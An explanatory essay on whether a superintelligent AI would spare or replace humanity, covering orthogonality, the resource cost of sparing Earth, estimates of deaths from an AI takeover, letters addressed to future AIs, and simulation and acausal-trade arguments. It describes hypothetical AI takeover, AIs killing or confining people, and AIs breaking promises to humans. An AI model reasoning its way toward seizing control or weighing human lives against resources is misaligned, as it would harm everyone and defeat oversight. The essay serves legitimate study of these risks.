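# Whether a Superintelligent AI Would Preserve Human Civilisation or Replace It

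## The question and what counts as preserving a civilisation

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best human thinking in practically every field. No such system exists, but philosophers and computer scientists have long asked what one would do with humanity if it came to hold more power than any government. Suppose it could compare human civilisation with every alternative it can model or build, such as other human societies, populations of minds running on computers, and worlds with nobody in them. Would it keep human civilisation, and could it be right to replace it with something better? The first question is about prediction and the second is about ethics. What the AI would do could differ completely from what it ought to do, because great capability does not guarantee ethical behaviour.

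Superintelligence has no agreed threshold, as Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* points out. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, sets a demanding one. It requires a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it excels at only one thing. Even a system that met this threshold would remain subject to physics and the limits of computation, so "every alternative" has to mean every alternative within its reach.

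An AI's objective is the standard by which it ranks outcomes. Its makers may write the standard down, or the AI may acquire it in training, where it can differ from what they intended. An AI doesn't need feelings to have an objective. A chess program has one if it ranks positions by its chance of winning. The term includes what philosophers call final goals. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on the philosopher Nick Bostrom, explains these as the goals that everything else an agent does is meant to serve. Money, for example, is rarely a final goal, though the things people buy with it may be.

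A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer and may have experiences and interests. A faithful emulation of a human brain would probably be one, and a superintelligence might be. Genewein and colleagues note that an operator can copy a computer program together with its memories, halt it for any length of time, restart it, or move it to a faster machine. Nobody has settled whether anything running on the machine would have experiences. The blog essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) raises the possibility that consciousness accompanies only a tiny share of the useful ways to process information. If so, machines could outcompete humanity and leave a universe full of activity in which nobody experiences anything.

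### From *Mind Children* to 2026

The title of *Mind Children* (1988), by the Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec, presents intelligent machines as humanity's offspring. Seen that way, the end of biological humanity can look like one generation making room for the next. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) drew attention to a less comfortable possibility, that the offspring might have nothing in common with their parents. In an earlier paper, *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he described human minds as a small, tight cluster in the space of all possible minds, where the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill are close neighbours. An artificial mind could be very far from both.

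In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk, at Musk's 44th birthday celebration, of being a "specieist", someone who prefers humans to the digital life-forms of the future, according to a press report quoted in *Should The Future Be Human?*. Musk told the story again in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he had co-founded and later left. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports his testimony that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had replied that this would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk also said that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist.

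This is one side's account, and Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it "oft-told". Musk also had a reason to tell it. According to Roytburg's *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026), his case rested on the claim that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, while OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had simply lost a power struggle. The testimony is therefore weak evidence of what Page believes, but it does show where the disagreement lies. In Musk's telling, the two men disagreed about whether it would be a loss if machines displaced people, not about whether that might happen. The position that Musk ascribes to Page is now called successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place.

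By late 2026 some developers were treating superintelligence as a practical matter. That November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it "is arriving" and that AI models would clearly become intelligent enough to automate all of AI research (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*). He was responding to a claim that a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic had used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Two organisations reviewed the proof's computer code and said they were confident that it was correct, according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*.

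### Why intelligence does not settle what an agent wants

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom formulated in 2012, holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go together with nearly any final goal. It is the main argument against relying on many people's first thought, that a mind far more intelligent than ours would also be wiser about right and wrong and so would treat us well. The name comes from geometry, where two axes of a graph are orthogonal if they stand at right angles, so that a point's position along one does not fix its position along the other.

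One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. A slightly cleverer version counts faster. A much cleverer one models tides and erosion, designs better sensors, and works out how much sand tourists carry away. A superintelligent version would understand the tourists very well, including what they love about the beach, why they would think it wrong for a machine to drive them off it, and which arguments would get them to leave quietly. This knowledge would improve its plans, but because it judges each plan by how much it helps the count, the knowledge gives it no reason to care about the tourists or to doubt that sand is worth counting.

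Much depends on what "intelligence" means. Bostrom uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends, which he distinguishes from a richer notion of rationality. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except when they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a twinge on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom can accept that, because the man could still plan flawlessly and so be intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

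In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical constructions and as physical systems. His theoretical case is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that Genewein and colleagues treat as the upper limit of machine intelligence. AIXI maximises average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Each task has its own reward function, a rule that scores what happens. The mathematics therefore does not specify a goal, and the same ideal reasoner will pursue whatever the reward function favours. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong also needs the argument about physical systems.

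If the orthogonality thesis is right, an AI's being very intelligent is not enough to conclude that it would be benevolent. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, and it doesn't give a probability that any particular AI would be indifferent to people. Bostrom allows for some exceptions. For example, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also thinks people could sometimes predict what a superintelligence would want. If its designers knew how to install a goal reliably, their intentions would be a guide, and an AI made by emulating a human brain might inherit human motives, though the process could corrupt them.

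Moral realists, who hold that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them, have grounds to doubt even this much. *What might superintelligences value?*, an essay on Oxford University Press's blog, frames the doubt as a dispute between the views of two eighteenth-century philosophers, David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that learning about the world can show an agent how to get what it wants, but should not change what it fundamentally wants. According to the essay, Kant's followers hold that some things really are worth wanting, and that the desires of rational beings will converge as their knowledge grows. The essay suggests this might happen to an AI because knowledge helps with any goal, so every rational agent seeks it. In trying to understand the universe fully, a superintelligence might discover a God, a cosmic purpose or some other source of value, and the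 discovery might transform its desires. An AI that can reprogram itself could undergo a far more thorough conversion than any human being.

Bostrom replies that even if moral facts exist and nobody could fully grasp them without being moved by them, an AI might reason impeccably about means and ends while lacking the faculty needed to grasp them. The sand counter could be such a machine. Oxford University Press's essay accepts that a narrow but extremely effective machine of this sort is possible. But it also argues, in a point Bostrom's reply does not address, that an AI that reliably looks after people would have to understand from the inside what it is like to have hopes, pains and relationships. Such an AI would be a rational agent in the full sense, and so the kind of agent whose values might converge.

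Convergence may not be good for humans, though. The essay ends with superintelligences that were designed to be friendly but come to realise that humans do not matter, and reluctantly set them aside for a higher purpose. Moral realism is reassuring only if moral facts exist, the AI would discover them, it would act on them, and they favour keeping human beings. The essay presents the first three as possibilities and gives a reason to doubt the last. A reader's comment on the essay objects that Kant's moral principle is purely formal and directs nobody towards any particular end, so it is a poor basis for predicting that all rational agents will want the same things. Moral realism does give a reason to doubt that a superintelligence would keep its original goal, but much less reason to think that people would be safe.

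### Four forms of preservation

Even if an AI has some reason to preserve humanity, it might do so in ways that most people would regard as a catastrophe, because "preserving humanity" can mean at least four things.

The least demanding standard for preserving a civilisation is keeping a record of it, such as texts, films, genomes and perhaps a detailed scan of every city. An AI that valued information about humans could be satisfied with this, as a historian studying a vanished people might be, but keeping a record does not keep anyone alive. A stored emulation of someone's brain complicates this slightly because it is a record that a computer could restart, though nobody is living that life until a computer does so.

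An AI might instead keep a small captive population, say a few thousand people in a place it controls. Living people can answer questions that no archivist thought to ask. That is a reason to keep some people alive, but hardly a reason to keep eight billion, and it has no bearing on whether they should be free. A captive population would also satisfy any argument that rests only on the survival of the species, even if nearly everyone now alive had died.

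On a protected Earth, people keep their planet and the AI takes what lies beyond it. *Should The Future Be Human?* includes a version of this in what it calls the optimistic story, in which machines and cyborgs set off to colonise the galaxy while most humans stay behind. An AI would have a reason to choose this outcome if it believed killing people was wrong, but not if it were merely curious about them. It could still decide which technologies people may develop and whether they may ever leave Earth, and a rule against killing gives it no reason to let people make those decisions themselves.

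A self-governing civilisation is one whose members make those decisions themselves, sometimes badly, and can change course afterwards. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that Wang called for something like this in a post, writing "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" and asking for a future in which all humans have greater agency. A protected Earth could fail to be self-governing even if everyone on it were healthy and content. An argument for this form has to show that it matters who decides, as well as who survives and how well they live.

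The four are not necessarily in order from worst to best. Someone who cares about suffering could reasonably think a miserable captive population is worse than a good archive with no people.

Replacement means ending human civilisation and using its resources for beings or societies judged better, and it can happen without violence. In one branch of the same optimistic story, humans die out, perhaps because machine companions proved more fun than real relationships, and the machines remember them fondly. Humanity counts as a success by the standard of the record, but it is gone by the other three standards. In the essay's pessimistic story, a machine turns the galaxy into paperclips and destroys even the record, because the archives are made of atoms it can use.

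### Three kinds of AI

How much humanity could hope for depends on the AI's objective. Three simplified kinds of objective cover most of the arguments, though a real system might combine them.

One of the three AIs tries to bring about the morally best world. It is the only one whose actions depend directly on arguments about what would be right, which makes it the most reassuring of the three and, in one respect, the most troubling. If it concluded that some other civilisation would be better than ours, its good intentions would lead it to replace us. It could also be wrong, and the error might be permanent if it led to value lock-in, in which one set of values governs the future for so long that it can no longer be corrected.

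Another kind of AI finds humans interesting, in that its objective gives weight to learning about them or observing them. This differs from studying people for useful knowledge. *Should The Future Be Human?* notes that even a paperclip maximiser will want to study physics, if only to build better paperclip machines. Such a machine might study people for the same kind of reason and stop once it knew enough to get its way. An AI with a lasting interest in humans would have a reason to keep studying them, but a record or a captive population might be enough for that. Interest is also different from concern, since an entomologist can find ants interesting without caring what happens to them.

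The indifferent AI has an objective that does not value human survival for its own sake. The sand counter and the paperclip maximiser are examples. Such an AI is not hostile to people, and it might leave them alone or even protect them if that served its purposes. A proof that humanity deserves to survive would not change its plans, even if it understood the proof. Its treatment of people would depend on how much they could help or hinder its objective.

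## What sparing humanity would cost an AI and what it might gain

Whether an indifferent AI spared people would depend on what it had to give up to do so and what it gained in return. Sparing them would almost certainly take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, but it is much less clear that this would protect anyone.

### The price of Earth's sunlight

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that the Solar System is so big that superintelligences would leave Earth alone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that such systems would kill everyone, answers them in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He supposes that an AI encloses the Sun in a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that absorbs all its light. To keep Earth habitable, it would have to leave a gap. Earth's disc has a radius R of about 6,400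 kilometres, and by the time sunlight gets here it has spread over a sphere whose radius d is about 150 million kilometres. The share that Earth intercepts is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (R ÷ 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, which he puts at $170 billion. The same share of it is $77, and nobody can count on getting $77 from Arnault merely because he wouldn't miss it. If he spent the money on an expensive biscuit, it would be mainly because he wanted the biscuit, rather than because he was rich. Random generosity would hardly make any particular gift more likely, because his fortune would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible gifts than that.

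If an AI did want people to live, they would need so little energy that the size of the Solar System would barely matter. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky estimates that 800 gigawatts would sustain all of humanity. That is roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that falls on Earth, though the estimate ignores the energy lost when plants turn light into food.

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues that an AI that cared nothing for plants and animals would burn them for fuel as long as it got more energy from them than it spent collecting them. It could do this while also using the Sun's energy. Soares also thinks people would be a nuisance because, having built one superintelligence, they might build another. He expects that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. A commenter on his post doubts this, because several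 superintelligent guards for every person would need little energy compared with the people themselves.

### The price of waiting

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, complains in a comment on Soares's post that it puts no numbers on any of this. He guesses that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. He worries less about the Dyson sphere than about very fast industrial growth, which could wreck the climate as a by-product. He guesses that growing carefully enough to keep Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year.

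A month's delay is probably the largest loss an AI would take by sparing humanity, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies keep passing out of reach of anything that sets off from here. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe. (An "unaligned" AI is one whose goals differ from what people intended.) A month therefore loses about one part in 60 billion, which lies within Christiano's range. That is a quarter of a galaxy, or some 25 billion stars if a typical galaxy has 100 billion. The gap in the Dyson sphere loses less than a billionth of one star's output, so an AI could be willing to give up Earth's sunlight and still refuse to wait.

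Alien civilisations expanding towards us could increase what an AI loses by delaying, because they could take territory first. Matolcsi thinks the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would have reached Earth by now. On that basis, a year's delay would reduce what the AI gains by at most one part in a hundred million.

Christiano concludes that even a slight preference for or against humans would outweigh such small costs. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, on strangers they barely care about and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks an AI's preferences are likely to be just as messy, and knows of no intelligent system that would reliably care nothing about the civilisation that made it.

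Christiano puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. In his view, most of that risk comes from reasons other than saving resources. If AIs were fighting one another, a few days' head start could decide who wins, so a delay to spare people that would hardly matter to AIs as a group could be ruinous for one of them. A weak AI might kill people because it had no safer way to stop them interfering. An AI might also have some use for Earth in particular, or dislike people.

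### Estimates of how many people would die

Ryan Greenblatt gives the most detailed figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). If AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, he expects that about half of living people would die, and he puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He also counts people as dead if their brains are changed so drastically, without consent, that they become very different people, or if they are scanned into a computer and would object to this on reflection.

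Industrial expansion contributes most to Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they cared slightly or because some other power would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a small motive would fail to save people, so the chance that the motive exists and works is about 70%. He also thinks there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would care much more than slightly, and after allowing for this, he puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion at 15%.

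AIs that actively wanted to kill or alter people add about four percentage points to Greenblatt's estimate of the chance of extinction, and killing during the takeover adds roughly five more. In the 75% of cases where humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so expected deaths total 25% plus 0.75 × 35%, or about half of all people. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and speculative, and none of these numbers is based on measurement. The breakdown is still useful because critics can say which number is wrong.

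An average of one half can also mislead, because an outcome near one half may be unlikely. A critic writing in 2026 put expected deaths after a takeover at about 89%, arguing that an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. In the critic's view, people who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight, and would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths down while they work, but deaths can rise suddenly once they fail. The critic compares this with fatal air crashes, of which about half kill everyone on board and few kill a middling share.

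The point about resistance is good, because Greenblatt's middling cases require an AI that cares enough to keep some people alive but not enough to spare billions of others. The air crash is a weaker comparison, because an aircraft can't choose how hard to hit the ground, whereas a sufficiently capable AI might disarm people without killing them. Part of the disagreement is about how to classify outcomes, since the critic puts a tiny population in zoo-like conditions in the same category as extinction.

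### Whether slight concern would be enough

Suppose an AI gives human welfare a weight of one in a million and gives everything else it wants the remaining weight. It must decide what share h of its resources to spend on people. If returns are linear, twice the resources always do twice as much good, and the AI's score is

0.999999 × (1 − h) + 0.000001 × h.

Moving a unit of resources to people adds a millionth of a point to the AI's score and subtracts almost a whole point. The AI scores highest when h is zero and people get nothing, so giving people a small weight does not guarantee them even a small share.

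Now suppose returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of resources adds the same amount and the first scrap is worth much more than the last. The score becomes

0.999999 × ln(1 − h) + 0.000001 × ln(h).

It peaks where the gain from a little more h equals the loss, which happens when 0.000001 ÷ h = 0.999999 ÷ (1 − h), so h = 0.000001. People get a millionth of everything. If "everything" is the Sun's output, that is about 2,200 times the sunlight that reaches Earth.

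The result depends on the shape of the human part of the score. People still get about a millionth if only the returns on their welfare diminish and the AI's other aims are linear. They get nothing if the returns on their welfare are linear and those on the AI's other aims diminish. The logarithm is also a generous assumption, because it makes the loss of people's last resources infinitely bad. If the first resources they received were very valuable but not infinitely so, a small enough weight on their welfare would again leave them with nothing.

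An AI's concern for people who already exist might take the form of a fixed penalty for each one it kills. A reader of Greenblatt's post imagines an AI that loses one point for every living person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it uses for itself. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as giving up eight million stars, so it would give up the Solar System to avoid killing them. The reader expects it to slow its expansion too, but on Ord's figures, with 100 billion stars to a galaxy, it would lose eight million stars in only about 14 minutes of delay. This AI would spare people if it could do so without waiting, perhaps by moving them into a shelter, and would otherwise let them die.

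An AI's concern for humans could also benefit beings other than the people now alive. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expects it to build an improved copy of them. He compares this with people who preserve a wilderness and then alter it to suit their tastes, for example by ending the suffering of wild animals. An AI with logarithmic returns might set aside a millionth of its resources for "human welfare" and spend none of it on anyone now alive.

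Slight concern for people might lead an AI to spare them, but an equally slight wish to use Earth for something else could prevail instead. If killing people would gain the AI a billionth of its resources, and it valued their survival at a millionth, its concern would outweigh the gain a thousand times over. But its wish to turn Earth into a giant data centre, one of Christiano's examples, could be just as strong. If it valued the data centre at two millionths and people's survival on Earth at one millionth, it would build the data centre even though it cared about people. It could satisfy both wishes by moving everyone to a space habitat, so slight concern protects people better than it protects the place where they live. Such concern would not protect them from an AI that slightly preferred them dead.

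Greenblatt gives other reasons why an AI's slight concern for humans might not save them. An impatient AI could count a month's delay as a large loss, although it would also have less reason to seize power for the sake of the distant future. AIs in an industrial race might each find that sparing humans meant giving up a substantial share of what they could win. An AI might also never act on its concern, just as people and organisations almost never manage to carry out tasks that need extremely few resources but matter very little to them and are unrelated to their other work. An AI in charge of a vast industrial expansion might be better at this, but that is not obvious.

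All this assumes that the AI would care slightly about humans. Soares thinks that making an AI care even a tiny bit, and keep caring as it becomes far more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good goals. The reader who proposed the points system puts the chance of slight care at no more than 10 to 15%, mostly because of possible dealings with aliens, while Greenblatt puts it at 85%. A commenter on Soares's post suggests a less demanding motive. An AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of other beings without being fond of them. It would not create humans if there were none, but it would avoid harming those it found. There is no agreed way to estimate how likely this is, and it affects the outcome more than the value of the sunlight the AI would give up.

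### Letters to a future AI

Some people have tried to give an indifferent AI reasons to spare us by writing to it. The most elaborate attempt, Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), contains around 40 arguments. Turchin assumes that any AI trying to improve itself will read what people have written about AI. He lists earlier efforts, including a book with a preface addressed to future AIs and complex pictures that an artist makes out of numbers, hoping such an AI will find people entertaining.

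A superintelligence could think of any sound argument in these letters for itself, but Turchin replies that this might happen too late. He is writing mainly for a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent, and that might kill people before it has thought the matter through. He puts the chance that his message would make an unsafe AI safer at about 1%. He also tells the AI that at least one of several extraordinary claims about himself is true, such as that he is a messenger from the owners of a simulation. He does this so that nobody else can use the same trick for selfish ends, but an AI that believed him might also believe the next person who tried it.

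Turchin's most sensible argument is about option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open. An AI that spares people can still kill them later, but it may not be able to bring them back once it has killed them. It should therefore wait if the chance that people will prove useful, multiplied by how useful they would be, is greater than what it would lose by keeping them. People might be useful in a way that a young AI has not yet thought of.

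However, a small captive population would preserve most of the options, and an AI able to rebuild people from genomes and brain scans could preserve nearly as many without keeping anyone alive. Turchin himself asks the AI to freeze or scan our brains first if it must kill us. The options also lose value as the AI learns more, because it may eventually be confident that people have no further use, even as objects of study. The argument is strongest early on, when the AI knows least and can't easily scan brains.

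### Trade and reputation

According to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates this with two imaginary countries. On its own, Freedonia can make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns in 26 hours, while Sylvania, which is slower at making both, needs 50 hours to make the same amount. If Sylvania makes extra hot dogs and trades 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45 to end up with the same food as before. The law seems to imply that people would have a place in an economy run by superintelligences.

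The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians keep living on their land. Freedonia might do better still by taking it. Trade protects people only if they produce more for the AI than it could produce with the food, space and energy they use. When cars arrived, owners sent many horses to the glue factory because the horses' work no longer covered the cost of their hay.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a superintelligence would find people useful enough to keep. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points to chess, where a human and an AI together beat a human but lose to an AI playing alone. Doctors who combine their judgement with an AI's often diagnose worse than the AI alone. An AI that wanted a variety of opinions could design many AIs that differ from one another more than people do and use less energy. People also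 could not rely on a contract with a superintelligence because, as *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* on the same site observes, they would have no way to punish it for breaking its word.

Turchin has a better case for the period before an AI is secure. While people can still switch it off, openly attacking them could be fatal to it, and it could get much of what it wanted by selling them medicines that slow ageing. He argues that it should keep cooperating until no human weapon can harm it, after which it would not need to kill anyone for safety. That may be true, but it would also no longer need to trade with people.

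Other powerful beings might give the AI a more lasting reason to spare humanity. Turchin suggests that aliens, rival AIs or the AI's own successors could judge it by how it treated its makers, much as people judge a man by how he treats children and animals. Other letter-writers add that seizing everything humans own could look like contempt for property rights and make other AIs less willing to trade with it. Yet powerful parties can respect one another's property while ignoring everyone else's. A commenter on Soares's post gives the example of the colonial powers, which fought one another constantly and still dispossessed the people whose lands they entered.

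Aliens would also have to care about humans in particular. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's post points out that a merely kind alien might be just as happy with a trillion other contented beings. An AI that wanted something to show or sell to aliens might need to keep only stored brains, which Soares considers plausible.

### The chance of being inside a test

Turchin's remaining argument applies even if people are of no use to the AI. A young AI can't be sure that its surroundings are real. It might be in a simulation run to test how it treats weaker beings, and how it is treated afterwards might depend on the result.

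Let p be the AI's credence, its estimate of the probability, that it is in a test that rewards sparing people. Let R be its stake, the difference between what it gets if it passes and what it gets if it fails, and let c be the cost of sparing people. An AI that spares them pays c and has a chance p of gaining R, so its expected gain is p × R − c. Sparing them is worthwhile if

p × R > c.

Strictly, the AI pays the full cost only if its world is real, but that makes little difference when p is small.

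Turchin suggests a probability of 0.5 that the AI is in a simulation, 0.1 that the simulation is testing its behaviour, and 0.1 that the test is about violence towards its makers. Multiplying these gives p = 0.005. He asks for a millionth of the AI's resources, so c = 0.000001. If the testers switch off any AI that fails, it would lose everything, so R = 1. The expected benefit of sparing people is then 5,000 times what the AI gives up. If p were a thousand times smaller, the benefit would still be five times what the AI gives up.

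The weak point may be R, the value the AI places on what it would gain in a simulation. Donald Hobson, commenting on an early version of Turchin's letter, pointed out that an AI might care only about the real world. R would then be zero, and multiplying it by any probability of being in a simulation would still give zero, so the AI would act as though its world were real. Turchin answers that developers may test a copy of an AI before they release it. An AI that failed would never get to act in the real world, so even an AI that cares only about the real world has a reason to pass.

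A more general objection is that the testers could reward the opposite behaviour. They might be looking for an AI that puts its objective ahead of sentiment, or one that no imaginary audience can manipulate. If q is the AI's credence in testers of this kind and S is what it would lose with them by sparing people, the condition becomes

p × R − q × S > c.

If p equals q and R equals S, the rewards cancel out, and sparing people is a pure loss of c. If p is 0.005, q is 0.0049, and R and S are both 1, the difference is 0.0001, which is still a hundred times a cost of one millionth. The argument therefore favours sparing people if the AI thinks friendly testers are even slightly more likely than hostile ones, and favours killing them if it thinks hostile testers are slightly more likely.

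Turchin replies that the two sides are not equal, because extermination is irreversible and the AI can make the risk from living people as small as it likes. His argument gives the AI a reason to wait, but it gives little indication of who the testers are. Matolcsi addresses that question better by asking who would bother to simulate Earth just as its people were building their first superintelligence. He thinks the descendants of a successful humanity would have at least as much reason as anyone else, and probably more. This makes friendly testers more plausible, although he accepts that there may be too many possible simulators for the AI to guess what they want.

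### Bargaining across possible worlds

Matolcsi proposes that if humanity makes a superintelligence with good goals and settles a large part of the universe, it should then simulate many worlds like ours in which an unaligned AI takes over. Any simulated AI that left people alive and free on Earth would get ten planets in the real universe. One that harmed them, or tried to find out whether it was in a simulation before committing to spare them, would get at best a server to run on. An AI that took over in reality would not know whether it was in a simulation, so it might spare people in the hope of a reward.

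This meets Hobson's objection, because the reward is in the real world. Suppose an AI that spares Earth loses one planet if the world is real and gains ten if it is not. If it wants as many planets as possible, the condition for accepting is 10 × p > 1 − p, which holds when p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. Delay would make the AI lose far more than one planet, so Matolcsi says the successful humans should raise their offer to match. The arrangement is an example of acausal trade, in which parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict what the other would do.

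In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares had already argued against the idea that a paperclip maximiser would leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Matolcsi agrees with him that people today can't build a simulation good enough to fool a superintelligence, and that nobody can get half the universe by offering less than half a universe. But neither point applies if a civilisation with whole galaxies to trade asks for one planet and offers ten in return.

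Soares has other objections that do apply. One is that the successful humans may be too rare to pay. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, but less probable branches count for less. Soares imagines that success would have required 75 coin flips to go our way. Successful branches would then have a weight of one in 2⁷⁵, or about one in 4 × 10²², and he thinks they could barely buy humans in the failed branches a single star even if they spent everything. Ord's figures imply about 1.5 × 10²¹ reachable stars, so their entire wealth, weighted this way, would come to about a twenty-fifth of a star. That would easily cover Earth's sunlight, but not even a second of delay. Matolcsi replies that the AI should consider all civilisations roughly like ours, including those that began to differ 200 years ago, rather than the odds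 from our present position, and that many of those civilisations may have done better.

Soares also doubts that the survivors could guess what each AI wanted, since one might like paperclips and another gold obelisks. Matolcsi's simulators could observe this directly. The hardest question is whether they would give up the ten planets. A humanity that had survived might prefer to fill them with happy people, and giving up ten planets to save one looks like a bad trade under the total view, on which a greater sum of wellbeing is always better. Matolcsi promises to give from his own share and thinks a small group of like-minded people would be enough. Commenters answer that people cannot bind their distant future selves, just as a child cannot commit their adult self to spending a fortune on comics.

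Another commenter notes that a victorious AI could also run simulations, creating many copies of its younger self in worlds where sparing people earned nothing. This would make the human offer look less likely. If AIs usually win, they will usually have more resources for this than humans do. The same commenter thinks that simulations should not change the outcome much. In ordinary bargaining, a party that would win a fight one time in a thousand can expect about a thousandth of the prize. Whether that share gives people a billion years or only one depends on odds that nobody knows.

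### What the AI would have to keep

The four forms of preservation require vastly different amounts of material, so a reason that justifies one may not justify the next. Turchin estimates that a few milligrams of advanced computing material could store the information about humanity. A small group of people would need a space base of several thousand tonnes at most. Housing everyone in space, at ten tonnes each, would take about 100 billion tonnes, or less than one part in 100 billion of the easily reached solid material in the inner Solar System. Earth itself accounts for about half of that material. An AI that wanted to build a Dyson sphere quickly would therefore give up far more by leaving Earth in place than the sunlight figure suggests, although Earth's gravity makes its rock harder to mine than an asteroid's.

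| Form | What the AI gives up | Reasons that might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Milligrams of storage, by Turchin's estimate | Option value; something to sell to aliens |
| Small captive population | A space base of a few thousand tonnes | Option value; reputation; very slight concern for the species |
| Protected Earth | A 2.2-billionth of the Sun's light, half the inner Solar System's easily available solid material, and perhaps a month | Concern for living people and their home; testers or traders who insist on it |
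| Self-governing civilisation | The same, plus the risk that people build a rival AI | Concern for people's freedom; testers or traders who insist on that too |

Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's eventual resources, and that keeping people only as emulations might take a trillionth. An AI with very little reason to spare us would therefore have an incentive to choose emulation, which uses fewer resources.

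Testers and trading partners can ask an AI for more than the minimum, as Matolcsi does. He would give it ten planets for leaving humanity free on Earth, minus a deduction for everyone it killed while taking over, but only two for leaving some smaller population free. He would also give it two for killing people's bodies but emulating everyone afterwards, provided the emulations had real experiences. An AI that believed this offer would have a reason to preserve Earth, but it would still have to guess the terms, and other testers might ask for less.

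Even if an AI gave up everything Matolcsi asks of it, people would not have complete self-government. He wants to reward an AI that, among other things, stops people from building another dangerous AI and intervenes, as little as possible, if some new technology threatens to wipe them out. An AI acting out of self-interest would insist on at least that much control. It would let people run all their own affairs, including those that might endanger it, only if it valued their freedom or expected a reward from someone who did.

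## Whether interest in humans would protect them once AI can simulate history

An AI that keeps people because they are useful may stop needing them. Elon Musk hopes to give AI a more lasting motive by building one that tries to understand the universe. He expects it to keep humanity because humanity is interesting. But a superintelligence might be able to satisfy that interest by simulating human history on a computer, without keeping any humans.

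### Musk's argument

In July 2023, when his AI company xAI was new, Elon Musk said that a maximally curious AI would be pro-humanity because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as Earth is more interesting than Mars (quoted in Scott Alexander, *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023). He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use. In July 2025, around the time of xAI's Grok 4 model, he said only that AI would "most likely" be good for mankind (Hetzner, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*, 2025).

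Musk gave a much fuller version of this argument in February 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that nobody can understand the universe without existing and being curious, and that a curious mind would want to know where humanity will go. He argued that killing everyone would gain the AI very few extra robots or solar cells, and that it would lose "the information associated with humanity". He called this a matter of probability, and does not expect people to stay in charge of something vastly more intelligent than they are.

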